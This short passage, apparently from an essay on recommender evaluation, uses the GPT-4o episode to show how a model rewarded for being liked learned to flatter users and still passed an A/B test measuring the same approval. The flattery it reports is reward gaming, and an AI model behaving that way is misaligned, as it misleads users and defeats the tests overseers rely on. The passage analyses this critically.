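A recommender team could easily make the mistake OpenAI made with its chatbot GPT-4o. The A/B test measured whether users liked the new version, and training had rewarded the model for being liked, so a model that had learned to flatter people would tend to do well on both. A ranker trained on watch time will likewise tend to pass an A/B test that measures watch time. The experts' unease was the only evidence independent of the reward, and the hardest to quantify. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block future launches over such problems,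 even when the A/B results were good.
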